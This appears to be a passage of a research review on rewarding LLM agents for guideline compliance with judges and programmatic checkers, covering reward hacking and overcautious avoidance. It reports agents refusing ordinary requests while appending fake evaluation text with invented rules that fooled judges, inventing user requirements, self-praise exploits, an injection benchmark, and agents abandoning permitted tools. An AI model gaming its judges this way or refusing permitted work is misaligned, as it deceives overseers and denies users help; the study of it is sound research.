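Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, trained customer-service agents at ByteDance with a method called OlaMind. They first fine-tuned a model on reasoning patterns drawn from dialogues by expert human staff. They then trained it with GRPO, using a reward that combined a judge's scores from 1 to 5 for policy compliance, dialogue quality and tool use with a score against a checklist written for each case. To score compliance, the judge uses the service rules, the conversation and the agent's reply to check, for example, whether the agent followed the required steps and whether it made promises it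 had no authority to make.

For a second round of GRPO, Gao and colleagues started from a model newly fine-tuned on the best output of the first round. They added rewards for avoiding business risks, such as promising an outcome the platform can't guarantee, and for avoiding hallucinations. They count a reply as a hallucination if it invents facts, misuses the documents the agent retrieved, conflicts with how the business works or misses what the user needs. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

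| Stage | Compliance (1 to 5) | Replies with a business risk | Replies with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.75 | 49.1% | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 3.05 | 15.0% | 50.3% |
| First round of GRPO | 3.60 | 15.8% | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuned afresh | 3.42 | 18.4% | 46.2% |
| Second round of GRPO | 3.62 | 12.1% | 28.2% |

The risk and hallucination rates come from test cases built from past conversations that had these problems, so they are probably higher than in ordinary traffic.

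The first round of GRPO raised compliance by 0.55 points, but part of that gain may come from a change in the order of the model's reply and reasoning. The fine-tuned model wrote its reply before its reasoning, while the model from the first round reasoned first. In the second round, both versions replied first, and GRPO raised compliance by 0.20 points.

The scores also don't show how many replies broke a rule. The judge is prompted to compare several replies and give a 5 only to one that complies fully and is the best of the group, so a reply can score below 5 without breaking a rule.

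Removing the compliance score from the reward lowered compliance only slightly, from 4.19 to 4.11, in runs with an undisclosed commercial model. However, the checklist and the tool-use score also cover compliance, so the agent still earned rewards for it. Gao and colleagues did not train a version without any compliance reward.

The checklists, which a language model writes, can also work against a rule. In one example, a user asks whether closing an account would affect a linked shop. The agent handles only account recovery, so it should transfer the user. The checklist gives its highest weight, 5, to recognising this and to making the transfer, but it also penalises replies that contain only a tool call. A transfer with no message satisfies items with a total weight of 13. A friendly direct answer, which breaks the rule, could satisfy items for tone, reassurance, detail and formatting with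 a total weight of 16. The judge considers the items together instead of adding up their weights, so it may still prefer the transfer, but the checklist makes that less certain than it should be.

Stoianov and colleagues came closer to the direct test. They trained their support agent with and without multiplying the reward by a judge's compliance score, keeping the rest of the reward the same. With the multiplier, the share of text answers flagged for unsupported claims or broken rules fell from 26.7% to 17.2%. The share of conversations the agent answered in text rose from 70.0% to 79.8%, so the improvement did not come from answering less. The share of its responses that addressed the customer's need fell slightly, from 60.2% to 59.1%.

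The flagged share combines two problems, and Stoianov and colleagues don't report broken rules separately for those two runs. They report that their final agent broke a rule in 6.3% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for an agent that only learned to imitate GPT-5.5's answers.

### When the same judge trains and grades

If the same judge rewards the agent in training and grades it in the test, the test can't reveal reward hacking, because a reply that the judge wrongly passes in training will also pass in the test. Gao and colleagues name only one model and one prompt for scoring compliance, so they almost certainly used the same judge for both. For hallucinations and business risks, they state that the reward uses the benchmark's own detection method.

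Gao and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 200 cases. The compliance scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 and averaged 4.15 for the judge and 4.12 for the experts. Gao and colleagues don't say which agent wrote the replies in those cases, but no untrained model in their tests averaged more than 3.77, so the replies may well have come from a trained agent. If so, the experts' agreement that its replies were good would be some evidence against reward hacking.

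Stoianov and colleagues graded their agents with GPT-5.5, then had three more models re-score the final agent and the imitation-trained one. All four judges found fewer flawed answers from the final agent, but they disagreed about how many it gave. GPT-5.2 flagged 9.5% of the final agent's answers, while Kimi K3 flagged only 1.5%. Professional assessors also reviewed 800 live conversations with each agent and found critical errors in 0.9% of the final agent's conversations and 3.1% of the imitation-trained agent's. Both the assessors and the model judges therefore favored the final agent, but the two agents differed in their whole training method, not just in whether the reward included a compliance score.

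Gao and colleagues also tested OlaMind on live users, but this test does not measure compliance. Compared with the company's existing system, the share of sessions that users marked as resolved rose by an average of 23.67%, and the share transferred to human staff fell by 6.6%. Breaking a rule in the user's favour can improve both figures. In the wheelchair call, an agent that wrongly files the claim itself avoids a transfer, and the happy caller might mark the case as resolved.

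The live results also don't isolate the rewards' contribution. The fine-tuned version, without GRPO, had already raised resolution by 11.79% in one setting and 8.10% in the other. The final version reached 28.92% and 18.42%, but its rewards covered much more than compliance.

### Fine-tuned checkers in the reward

The drop in OlaMind's hallucinations is the clearest sign that a fine-tuned judge can be a useful reward. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate was between 45% and 50% at every earlier stage reported, then fell to 28.2% once Gao and colleagues added a judge fine-tuned to detect hallucinations. The commercial model's rate was 19.7% when trained with that judge and 32.7% without it, though their text gives the second figure as 27.7%, which conflicts with their results table.

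The researchers trained this judge on real replies rather than synthetic violations. People checked each reply that an early version flagged. Confirmed hallucinations became training examples, and false alarms became difficult examples of acceptable replies. Strong general models checked the replies that the judge passed, and the researchers discarded any on which the models disagreed with the judge. The resulting judge gave a useful signal even though it matched human labels in only 82.6% of 5,000 cases.

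However, the same judge measured the improvement. People who checked live dialogues after the launch found hallucinations in under 10% of them, but Gao and colleagues give no comparable figure for the earlier system. The judge checks facts, so its success doesn't show that a similar judge could teach an agent when to transfer a caller.

For guidelines, the nearest equivalent is the small fine-tuned classifier in the compliance checker of Liu, which works alongside a list of forbidden phrases. Liu doesn't describe the classifier's training data. The headline result is a fall in violations from 12% to 0.8%, but this compares the finished agent with an older system made up of several models. The figures for the stages in between suggest that the checker did little of the work:

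| Agent | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Older system | 12.0% |
| Fine-tuned only | 10.5% |
| GRPO, rewarded only for success or failure | 6.5% |
| GRPO, detailed reward with compliance penalty | 6.2% |
| Final agent, after GRPO and DPO | 0.8% |

Adding the compliance penalty and the other detailed scores lowered the violation rate by 0.3 points, or fewer than two queries in the 500-query test. Compared with the one above it, the final agent had a stricter reward for tool use and a round of DPO on pairs that compliance officers had labelled. Liu credits DPO with the drop in violations between these two agents. That seems likely, but Liu gives no violation rate for the final version of the reward before DPO.

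In one example, an adviser asks whether a client has made any large withdrawals recently. After GRPO alone, the agent reports a $500,000 withdrawal, adds that the client "may be losing confidence in the market" and recommends monitoring her emotional state. The checker passed this reply because it promises no returns and recommends no stocks, but the remark about her confidence is unsupported speculation. After DPO, the agent reports only the withdrawal.

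If DPO did make the difference, Liu's results support training on accurate compliance labels, but people assigned those labels. The task was hard for them too, since two officers agreed on 84% of cases before a third settled the rest. To replace them, a judge would need to match their decisions closely, which the checker evidently didn't do. Liu's test is also private, and the paper doesn't explain who or what counted the violations.

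Judges can also supply labels before reinforcement learning begins. *CODA* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to operate scientific software, using a judge built from open models. The judge looks at screenshots of a complete attempt and identifies whether the task succeeded, which steps were redundant and where the first mistake occurred. If it finds no faults, every action in the attempt becomes a correct example. Training with GRPO then rewards the agent for choosing the same type of action as the example, and more for a closer match, such as a click near the same spot.

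This avoids calling the judge for every new action. The trained agent outperformed the untrained one on four applications, but the judge assessed task success rather than rule compliance. For a customer-service agent, the method would suit tool calls such as transfers better than messages, because two compliant replies can be worded very differently.

### What correct violation labels are worth

Replacing the judge with a program shows how much an agent could gain from more reliable verdicts. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) does this with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles someone's bank account, travel plans or office files and encounters text planted to misdirect it, such as an instruction in a document to send money to a stranger. Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each of the three settings and compiled it into rules that a program can check before each tool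 call. One banking rule forbids a payment unless the user named the recipient or the recipient already appears in the account's records.

Qwen3-8B produced 2,351 rollouts by attempting the training tasks repeatedly. Yu fine-tuned it on 158 of them that completed the task without a violation, then trained it further with DPO. Each DPO pair used a successful, compliant rollout as the preferred example and a rollout from the same task that broke a rule as the rejected one. Yu cut off the rejected rollout just after the forbidden call.

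To find out what the violation labels contributed, Yu drew the better examples from the same set each time and varied which rollouts served as the worse ones. These are the results on new tasks, with the planted text present:

| Worse examples used in DPO | Share that contain a violation | Rollouts with a violation after training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | – | 37.2% | 35.5% |
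| None (fine-tuning only) | – | 28.8% | 40.2% |
| Failures without a violation | 0% | 31.9% | 41.0% |
| Successful attacks | 54% | 22.0% | 40.2% |
| Any failures | 55% | 20.2% | 45.1% |
| Violations found by the program | 100% | 10.3% | 39.9% |

DPO reduced violations only when the worse examples contained violations. When they contained none, the agent did no better than after fine-tuning alone. The smaller number of pairs in the version without violations (73 instead of 113) doesn't explain the gap, because when Yu cut the program's pairs to 73 as well, violations fell even further, to 6.2% in a single run.

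Using the program only to choose training examples helped much less. Fine-tuning on all successful rollouts left 30.8% with a violation, compared with 28.8% when Yu used only the compliant ones. Most successful rollouts already complied, so there was little to remove. A company with an accurate judge may therefore gain more from showing the agent its violations than from filtering its successful rollouts.

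The results also give a rough idea of how much the judge's accuracy matters. The violation rate fell almost linearly as the share of real violations among the worse examples rose from 0% to 55% to 100%. By that trend, a judge whose flags were 84% correct, the figure calculated earlier for a CompliBench-like mix of turns, would leave violations in about 14% of rollouts. This estimate is probably optimistic, because Yu's other worse examples were failed attempts, whereas a judge can wrongly flag entirely correct replies, which training would then discourage.

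Knowing where the violation occurred may also help. When Yu cut violating rollouts just after the forbidden call, 9.2% of the agent's rollouts had a violation, compared with 16.9% in a matching run that cut the same rollouts at a random point. The margin of error is wide enough that the difference could be close to zero. If the difference is real, it favours judges that label individual turns, such as Yang and colleagues', over judges that give one verdict on the whole dialogue.

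Some of the improvement carried over to new rules. After training only on the banking and travel tasks, the agent's violation rate on office tasks fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, close to the 14.1% it reached when the training included office tasks. But the settings share some tools, and most of the improvement came from fewer violations with those tools. The share of rollouts with a forbidden email fell from 16.1% to zero, while the share with a forbidden file deletion, which is possible only in the office setting, rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. The policies also share an important principle, that the agent shouldn't act on a person or item the user hasn't named. A new client's rulebook could differ much more from the training policies.

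Yu's rules are about security, so the experiment doesn't test skipped confirmations or required transfers in a service call. The program that labelled the training data also counted the violations in the test. The agent's wording can't affect the program's verdicts, but the program misses the same things in both the labelling and the test. For instance, it allows an unrequested payment if the recipient is already in the account's records and the user has asked for some other change.

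### Fewer violations by doing less

Part of Yu's improvement came from the agent avoiding actions that the rules sometimes permit. On the travel tasks, violations fell from 45.2% of rollouts to zero, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 33.3% to 16.7%. Two of the test tasks required the agent to change something, in both cases by creating a calendar event. The untrained agent completed them in 9 of 14 attempts, while the trained agent never did because it had stopped creating calendar events.

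Across all three settings, the completion rate on tasks that required a change barely moved, from 21.5% to 21.1%, because gains on the office tasks offset the losses on travel. A company that trains one agent on several workflows would have to check each workflow separately to notice that one had stopped working.

Yu also tested whether the agent could distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of the same tool. The test used 41 situations from the training tasks, each with a permitted and a forbidden version of a call. Training cut the share of forbidden calls that the agent made from 56.1% to zero, while the share of permitted calls it made rose slightly, from 19.5% to 24.4%. All the permitted calls that the trained agent made were payments or emails. It made no hotel bookings and created no calendar events, even when the rules allowed them, so it had learned the rule for some tools and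 avoided others.

The training data partly explain why. If an agent sees a tool only in bad examples, it can't tell whether the rule forbids the tool or just one use of it. Including permitted uses doesn't always solve this, since the travel data contained 25 legitimate calendar events. Yu also tried limiting each tool's bad examples to twice its number of legitimate uses. Overall task completion rose to 43.9% and violations were at 11.0%, but the agent still failed every travel task that required a change. A company training an agent on the wheelchair rule would need calls that require a transfer and similar calls that don't, such as a question about a delayed suitcase, though even that might not be enough.

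Yu applied DPO to the airline tasks of τ²-bench, which have ordinary customer-service rules. In 60 simulated conversations, the resulting agent never changed the database, so it made no forbidden changes but also none of the changes that customers needed. It still passed 31.7% of the tests because some tasks require no change. It had passed 40.0% before DPO, and the original, untrained agent passed 21.7%. Yu attributes the failure to the bad examples, which consisted mostly of the kinds of changes that the tasks required.

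Other results suggest that avoidance can be limited. Liu's extra pairs favouring helpful answers helped reduce excessive refusals, and Stoianov and colleagues' agent answered more customers after its compliance training. Both studies included helpfulness in what they rewarded. But Yu's better examples were also successful rollouts, so rewarding success doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep using every tool it needs.

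### Rewarding the order of steps

Yu's security rules mostly concern individual calls, but many guidelines set out a procedure. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, express procedures in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens before or after what. One of their examples is

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{search} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{cite}),$$

which means that at every point in the record (G), a search must be followed eventually (F) by a citation. A company could use the same form to require that a report of a damaged wheelchair is eventually followed by a transfer.

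A program checks each rule against the record of the agent's tool calls and gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all the rules}}.$$

If three rules have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and the agent breaks only the last, it gets partial credit, with a score of 0.83. A company can use the weights to make an identity check count for more than a minor formality.

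Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 300 short tasks, with 16 rollouts per task. The compliance score made up half of the reward. The other half was split between the correctness of the answer and how closely the agent's calls matched a correct sequence. During training, the average compliance score rose from 0.511 to 0.770.

The results on new tasks were similar:

| Test | Compliance, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
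|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark (360 tasks) | 0.562 → 0.775 | 13.4% → 57.2% |
| Two unseen procedures (39 tasks) | 0.628 → 0.803 | 7.7% → 46.2% |
| Familiar procedures, new tool names (39 tasks) | 0.647 → 0.772 | 23.1% → 61.5% |

The agent made far fewer tool calls on the full benchmark, 9.1 per task instead of 50.5, because it had stopped repeating calls that achieved nothing. It also got many more answers right, so it was not just avoiding the tools. It still failed every task that combined nested loops with branching, and the researchers suggest that it had no partial success on those tasks for the reward to reinforce.

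This is encouraging for guidelines that prescribe steps, but following the rules in this test is nearly the same as solving the task. The tools have names like "tool_a" and perform simple arithmetic, and the researchers derived each task's rules from its correct sequence of calls. In a real service call, a customer may want something the rules forbid, or the quickest solution may skip a required check. Elkoussy and Perez also didn't train a version without the compliance score, so the rewards for correct answers and matching sequences may have produced much of the improvement.

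### What a program can check and what needs a judge

A program can check anything that the agent's tool calls record reliably. This includes the order of steps, the number of calls, the amount of a refund and whether a transfer took place. It can't assess tone or decide whether an explanation was adequate. Many guidelines need both:

| Guideline | What a program can check | What needs a judge |
|---|---|---|
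| Verify identity before changing a booking | The verification call came before the change | Whether the agent gave away an answer while asking |
| Get confirmation before cancelling | The system recorded a confirmation first | Whether "I suppose so" counts as agreement |
| Transfer callers who report a damaged wheelchair and ask about compensation | A transfer took place | Whether the caller reported damage and asked about compensation |
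| Never promise investment returns | The reply contains no listed phrase | Whether the reply implies a promise |
| Explain the cancellation fee | The correct amount appears in the reply | Whether the explanation is clear and complete |
| Show empathy | Very little | Whether the response suits the caller's situation |

A company can change its systems so that a program can check some of the rules. For example, if the agent must record each customer confirmation with a tool call, a program can check that the call came before the cancellation. But the agent could record a confirmation that the customer never gave, so something still has to compare the record with the conversation.

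Elkoussy and Perez found little agreement beyond chance between a program and a language-model judge that checked agents' answers to questions about software projects. The program checked that every file name, identifier and number in an answer had appeared in a tool's output, while the judge assessed whether the evidence supported every claim. The program passed 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%. They agreed in 77.6% of cases, but mostly because both rejected so many answers, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.09. An answer can mention a file that the agent opened and still be wrong about what the file contains. An agent could also pass the program's check by refusing to answer, because a refusal contains no names or numbers to verify.

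Programs make mistakes too, usually because a rule as written doesn't quite match what its author meant. Yu's program flagged violations in 71 of the 570 successful rollouts in the training data. In 26 of those 71, the user had asked for the forbidden action, so more than a third of these flags were wrong, although Yu's training method left these examples out. Writing a rule as code also requires choosing one of its possible meanings. τ²-bench's airline rules require the agent to get confirmation before it changes a booking. Yu's program requires a separate confirmation for each change, and it would have found fewer violations if one confirmation could cover several changes.

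A program's advantage is that its mistakes are consistent and easy to trace. Yu's program records the rule behind each flag, so one faulty rule shows up as a cluster of similar errors. Yu recommends running the program on the untrained agent's rollouts before training and looking for requested actions that the program refuses. A company could test a judge the same way, but a judge may give different verdicts on two similar replies, so finding one mistake is less help in finding others.

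A program can also stay in place after training and block forbidden tool calls before they happen. Yu's program intervened in 39.2% of the untrained agent's rollouts but only 8.8% of the trained agent's. Blocking is harder for rules that only a judge can check, because the judge has to read each message before the customer sees it. A judge that reasons about every rule, like Kazemi Rad and colleagues', would keep a caller waiting. Training therefore matters most for the guidelines that a program can't enforce.

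## When does the agent learn to satisfy the judge instead of the guideline?

Training changes which violations an agent commits, so a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of dialogues may no longer reflect how well it judges that agent. Suppose that on calls like the wheelchair one, an untrained agent correctly transfers the caller in 50% of attempts, ignores the damage report in 45% and files the claim itself in 5%. A judge that flags every ignored report but accepts the self-filed claims catches 90% of the violations. After training eliminates the ignored reports, the agent is much better, but the judge catches none of its remaining violations.

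The missed violation can also spread. In a simplified model of training, each step multiplies the probability of a behaviour by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is its average reward and $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After $n$ steps, the ratio between behaviours $a$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{p_n(a)}{p_n(b)} = \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\, e^{n\eta (r_a - r_b)}.$$

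If the judge wrongly flags 5% of transfers and never flags a self-filed claim, the average reward is 0.95 for transfers and 1 for self-filed claims. With $\eta = 1$, 100 steps multiply the ratio of claims to transfers by 148, and the agent then files the claim itself in 94% of calls. GRPO clips its updates and samples only a few rollouts per prompt, so the real speed would differ, but a small difference in the judge's error rates on the two behaviours can decide which one the agent learns.

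An agent that learns to satisfy the judge instead of the guideline is reward hacking, which means the measured reward rises while the agent does less of what the reward was meant to measure. This can start late in training, because training can't reinforce a behaviour until the agent produces it in a rollout.

### Checking one judge with another

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) introduced the standard way to measure whether an agent is learning to satisfy the judge instead of the guideline. The method treats a stronger model, the reference judge, as the true standard. The reference judge labels the data used to train a smaller judge, and the smaller judge's scores are used to train the agent. The reference judge also scores the agent. Because the smaller judge learned from the reference judge, a widening gap between their scores is a sign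 of reward hacking. In the paper's experiments, the smaller judge's scores kept rising after the reference judge's scores had begun to fall.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale applied this method to LLM judges. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. It scored chat replies from 0 to 9, mainly on how precisely they carried out the request. The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges on about 164,000 of these scores.

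Some of the judges learned to output a score and nothing else. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well. These then had a round of GRPO that rewarded them for matching its score $s$ with their own score $\hat{s}$:

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}.$$

A score that was off by 3 points earned 0.89, and an unusable answer earned −1. This round mainly cut the share of malformed outputs, from 5–10% to under 1%.

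Liu and colleagues used three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters as agents, which answered single requests without tools. They trained each agent with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using one judge's expected score as the reward. Both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b then scored the agents' replies to 1,000 new requests.

Agents learned to exploit non-reasoning judges of every size. Most of these agents eventually got the top score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell sharply. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14B judge. Stopping training at the peak would keep some real improvement, but the training judge's scores alone wouldn't show when to stop.

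The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, slowed the decline but did not stop it. The 4B and 8B reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. The reference judge's scores for the agents they trained rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then climbed quickly to a very high level.

### An exploit that worked on both judges

Liu and colleagues found that the agent had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay about habits. It told the user that a rule prohibited the request and marked its reply as finished. It then added text that looked like part of an evaluation, which praised the refusal and cited an invented rule that fitted the request. In the judgment the researchers print, gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented rule as real and suggested a score of 9. The agent used this strategy consistently in the 100 outputs they inspected.

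The judge already had instructions to treat a reply as very poor if its author wrote it to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still didn't detect it.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared each reply with one from another model. The agent trained from Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on technical prompts. The agents trained from the two Qwen models didn't reach the same level. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 are OpenAI models from 2025, so newer judges or those from other developers might not accept the same replies.

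The small judges likely inherited gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so the same tricks worked on both. Agents also exploited judges trained without that reasoning, but gpt-oss-120b gave the resulting replies low scores, which supports this explanation.

The same could happen with the judge in CompliBench, which learned from reasoning written by GPT-5. If the two share weaknesses, GPT-5 would be a poor reference judge for an agent trained with the CompliBench judge. High scores from both could mean that the agent follows its guidelines, or that it has learned behavior both judges wrongly accept.

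### Why test accuracy doesn't predict the outcome

Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 test replies. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The table compares that agreement with what happened to the agents.

| Training judge | Agreement on the test set | Reference judge's scores for the agents |
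|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.72 | Fell |
| 8B, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 89.34 | Rose to a very high level |
| 4B, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.94 | Rose to a very high level |
| 8B, reasoning trained by GRPO alone | 85.99 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning trained by GRPO alone | 85.10 | Fell |

The third and fifth judges are the same size and only 3.35 points apart in agreement, but they produced very different agents. The 4B judges differ by less than a point. The 14B model with written criteria had the highest agreement but didn't prevent hacking. The agents that reached the "very high level" in the table did so by refusing, so that isn't a good outcome either.

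The test replies came from various existing language models, none of which had trained against these judges. The test therefore measured how well each judge scored ordinary replies, but the agents' scores came to depend on replies that ordinary models rarely write. A high score on CompliBench has the same limitation, because its simulated agent is not rewarded for hiding violations.

Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges on reasoning that averaged 43, 200 or 982 tokens. Agents exploited the 43-token judge most severely. The reference judge rated agents trained with the 200-token judge higher, and those trained with the 982-token judge higher still on average. Since the top scores came from refusals, this doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a judge safe.

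Two common precautions failed. In the first, gpt-oss-120b wrote criteria for each request, and the 14B judge used them both in training and when scoring the agent. This raised the judge's agreement from 87.82 to 89.72, but the agents exploited the judge in much the same way. The second was a penalty for drifting from the starting model, of the kind standard GRPO includes. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 with the 14B judge, and hacking occurred with all of them. The 2023 study had also found that such a penalty did not measurably improve scores from the reference model.

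Using an off-the-shelf judge did not solve the problem of agents learning to satisfy the judge instead of the guideline. When the judge was an untuned Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring, its scores rose quickly, but scores from gpt-oss-120b showed only limited improvement.

Asking the judge to compare two replies didn't help either. A fine-tuned 8B judge picked the same winner as gpt-oss-120b in 94.8% of test pairs when it reasoned and 90.0% when it didn't. Training with the non-reasoning judge again led to severe hacking. The agent trained with the reasoning judge learned to add made-up requirements to the user's request, all of which its reply met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine, which put the competing reply at a disadvantage. That agent scored 86.2% on Arena-Hard's technical prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%.

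### Judges that check written criteria

A guideline judge checks whether the agent did specific things, rather than scoring overall quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to this. The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the agent didn't see. A judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

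Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. They measured both against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

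$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\, N_t\, J_t}{\sum w\, N_t}.$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits it now but didn't at the previous check, and $J_t$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10 and the whole panel rejects some with a total weight of 4, the rate is 40%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, the panel considered most of what the weak judge newly rewarded to be wrong. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Repeating the medical run with the weak judge and 14B and 32B agents produced the same rise of about 25 points.

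The increase in wrong credits is better evidence of hacking than their level. Some credits appear between two checks because the judge's verdicts vary at random, and many of those would be wrong even if the agent had learned nothing. The panel also makes mistakes, although it agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders agree with each other.

The weak judge's agent did get worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The strong judge's agent kept nearly all of its gains. The strong judge is the same model that approved the refusals in Liu and colleagues' study, where scores took 700 to 1,000 steps to surge. Mahmoud and colleagues trained for only about 475 steps, so longer training might have produced a similar trick, although steps aren't directly comparable between the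 two studies.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't say. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted something related to the requirement in place of the requirement, as GPT-5 did when it accepted a claims intake instead of a transfer. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same. A better judge may therefore leave an agent fewer mistakes to exploit, but of the same kinds.

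### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal within the agent itself. They put the rubric in the agent's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how probable the agent found those same answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\right].$$

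The probabilities are averages per token. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, $\Delta$ is about −0.22. A value near zero means the agent already writes much as it would if it were given the rubric.

In all four main runs, $\Delta$ followed the panel's scores, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. It peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's scores did, whereas the training judge's scores peaked at or near the end of every run. With the weak judge, $\Delta$, unlike the reward, therefore showed when to stop training.

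A customer-service agent normally has its guidelines in the prompt throughout training, so the comparison doesn't apply directly. A company could remove the guidelines from the prompt to measure $\Delta$, but a value near zero might then mean only that the agent had memorised them, which would be a drawback if the company later changed them.

### When the criteria leave something out

An agent can also raise its reward without fooling the judge, if the criteria omit something that matters. A panel of three models compared answers from the medical agent trained with the strong judge to answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained agent's answers on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when judging without it.

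On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained agent's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual accuracy, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. They were also about 2.8 times as long.

The rubrics help explain why. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, had 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content had only 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that the agent met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train with rebalanced rubrics, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the decline.

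Operational guidelines may have a similar gap, since many of them require the agent to do something. Few rulebooks forbid an agent from asking for the same confirmation three times or reading out a disclosure that doesn't apply. An agent could do both and frustrate the caller without breaking any written rule, so even a perfectly accurate judge would detect no violation.

### How soon an agent finds a bias

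In ordinary training, it is hard to say when hacking begins, because nobody knows all of a judge's biases in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting biases. They trained Qwen3-4B with the reward

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b,$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's score for the task and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the reply. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the reply itself, and a rigid format. The researchers tested each on two tasks, following writing instructions and answering health questions.

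Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The researchers dated its start to the point where the gap between the two scores had widened and the feature had become common in high-scoring replies:

| Planted preference | Task | Odds ratio in early training | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
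| Rigid format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful replies during the first 60 steps. A feature that appeared in 20% of successful replies and 10% of unsuccessful ones would have a ratio of 0.25 / 0.11, or about 2.25. Within each task, the agent exploited a bias earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real task already encourages a feature that tends to accompany good replies, which gives the agent more chances to discover the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern firmly, but the order stayed the same when they changed the bonus size.

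Once hacking began, the feature usually spread fast. The exception was the rigid format, which Qwen3-4B produced in only 66% of attempts even when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most damage. On a test of instruction following, the agent trained with that bias scored 23.7, one trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, and the untrained model scored 31.7. On HealthBench, their scores were 36.1, 47.4 and 42.8.

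These results suggest that a judge's bias toward polite or sympathetic phrases would be among the first that a service agent learns to exploit, since good service replies often contain such phrases. But the planted bonus was large, and a second judge added the bonus whenever it detected the feature. Real biases are probably weaker and less consistent, so agents may take longer to exploit them.

Wang and colleagues also built a language-model detector that reads the training logs without access to the clean scores. It compares replies from early and late in training, predicts what has changed, and then searches for the step at which the change began. The best version's estimate of that step was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A stock phrase can look harmless in one reply, and the problem becomes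 clear only when the phrase starts to appear in most replies.

### Learning the judge's vocabulary

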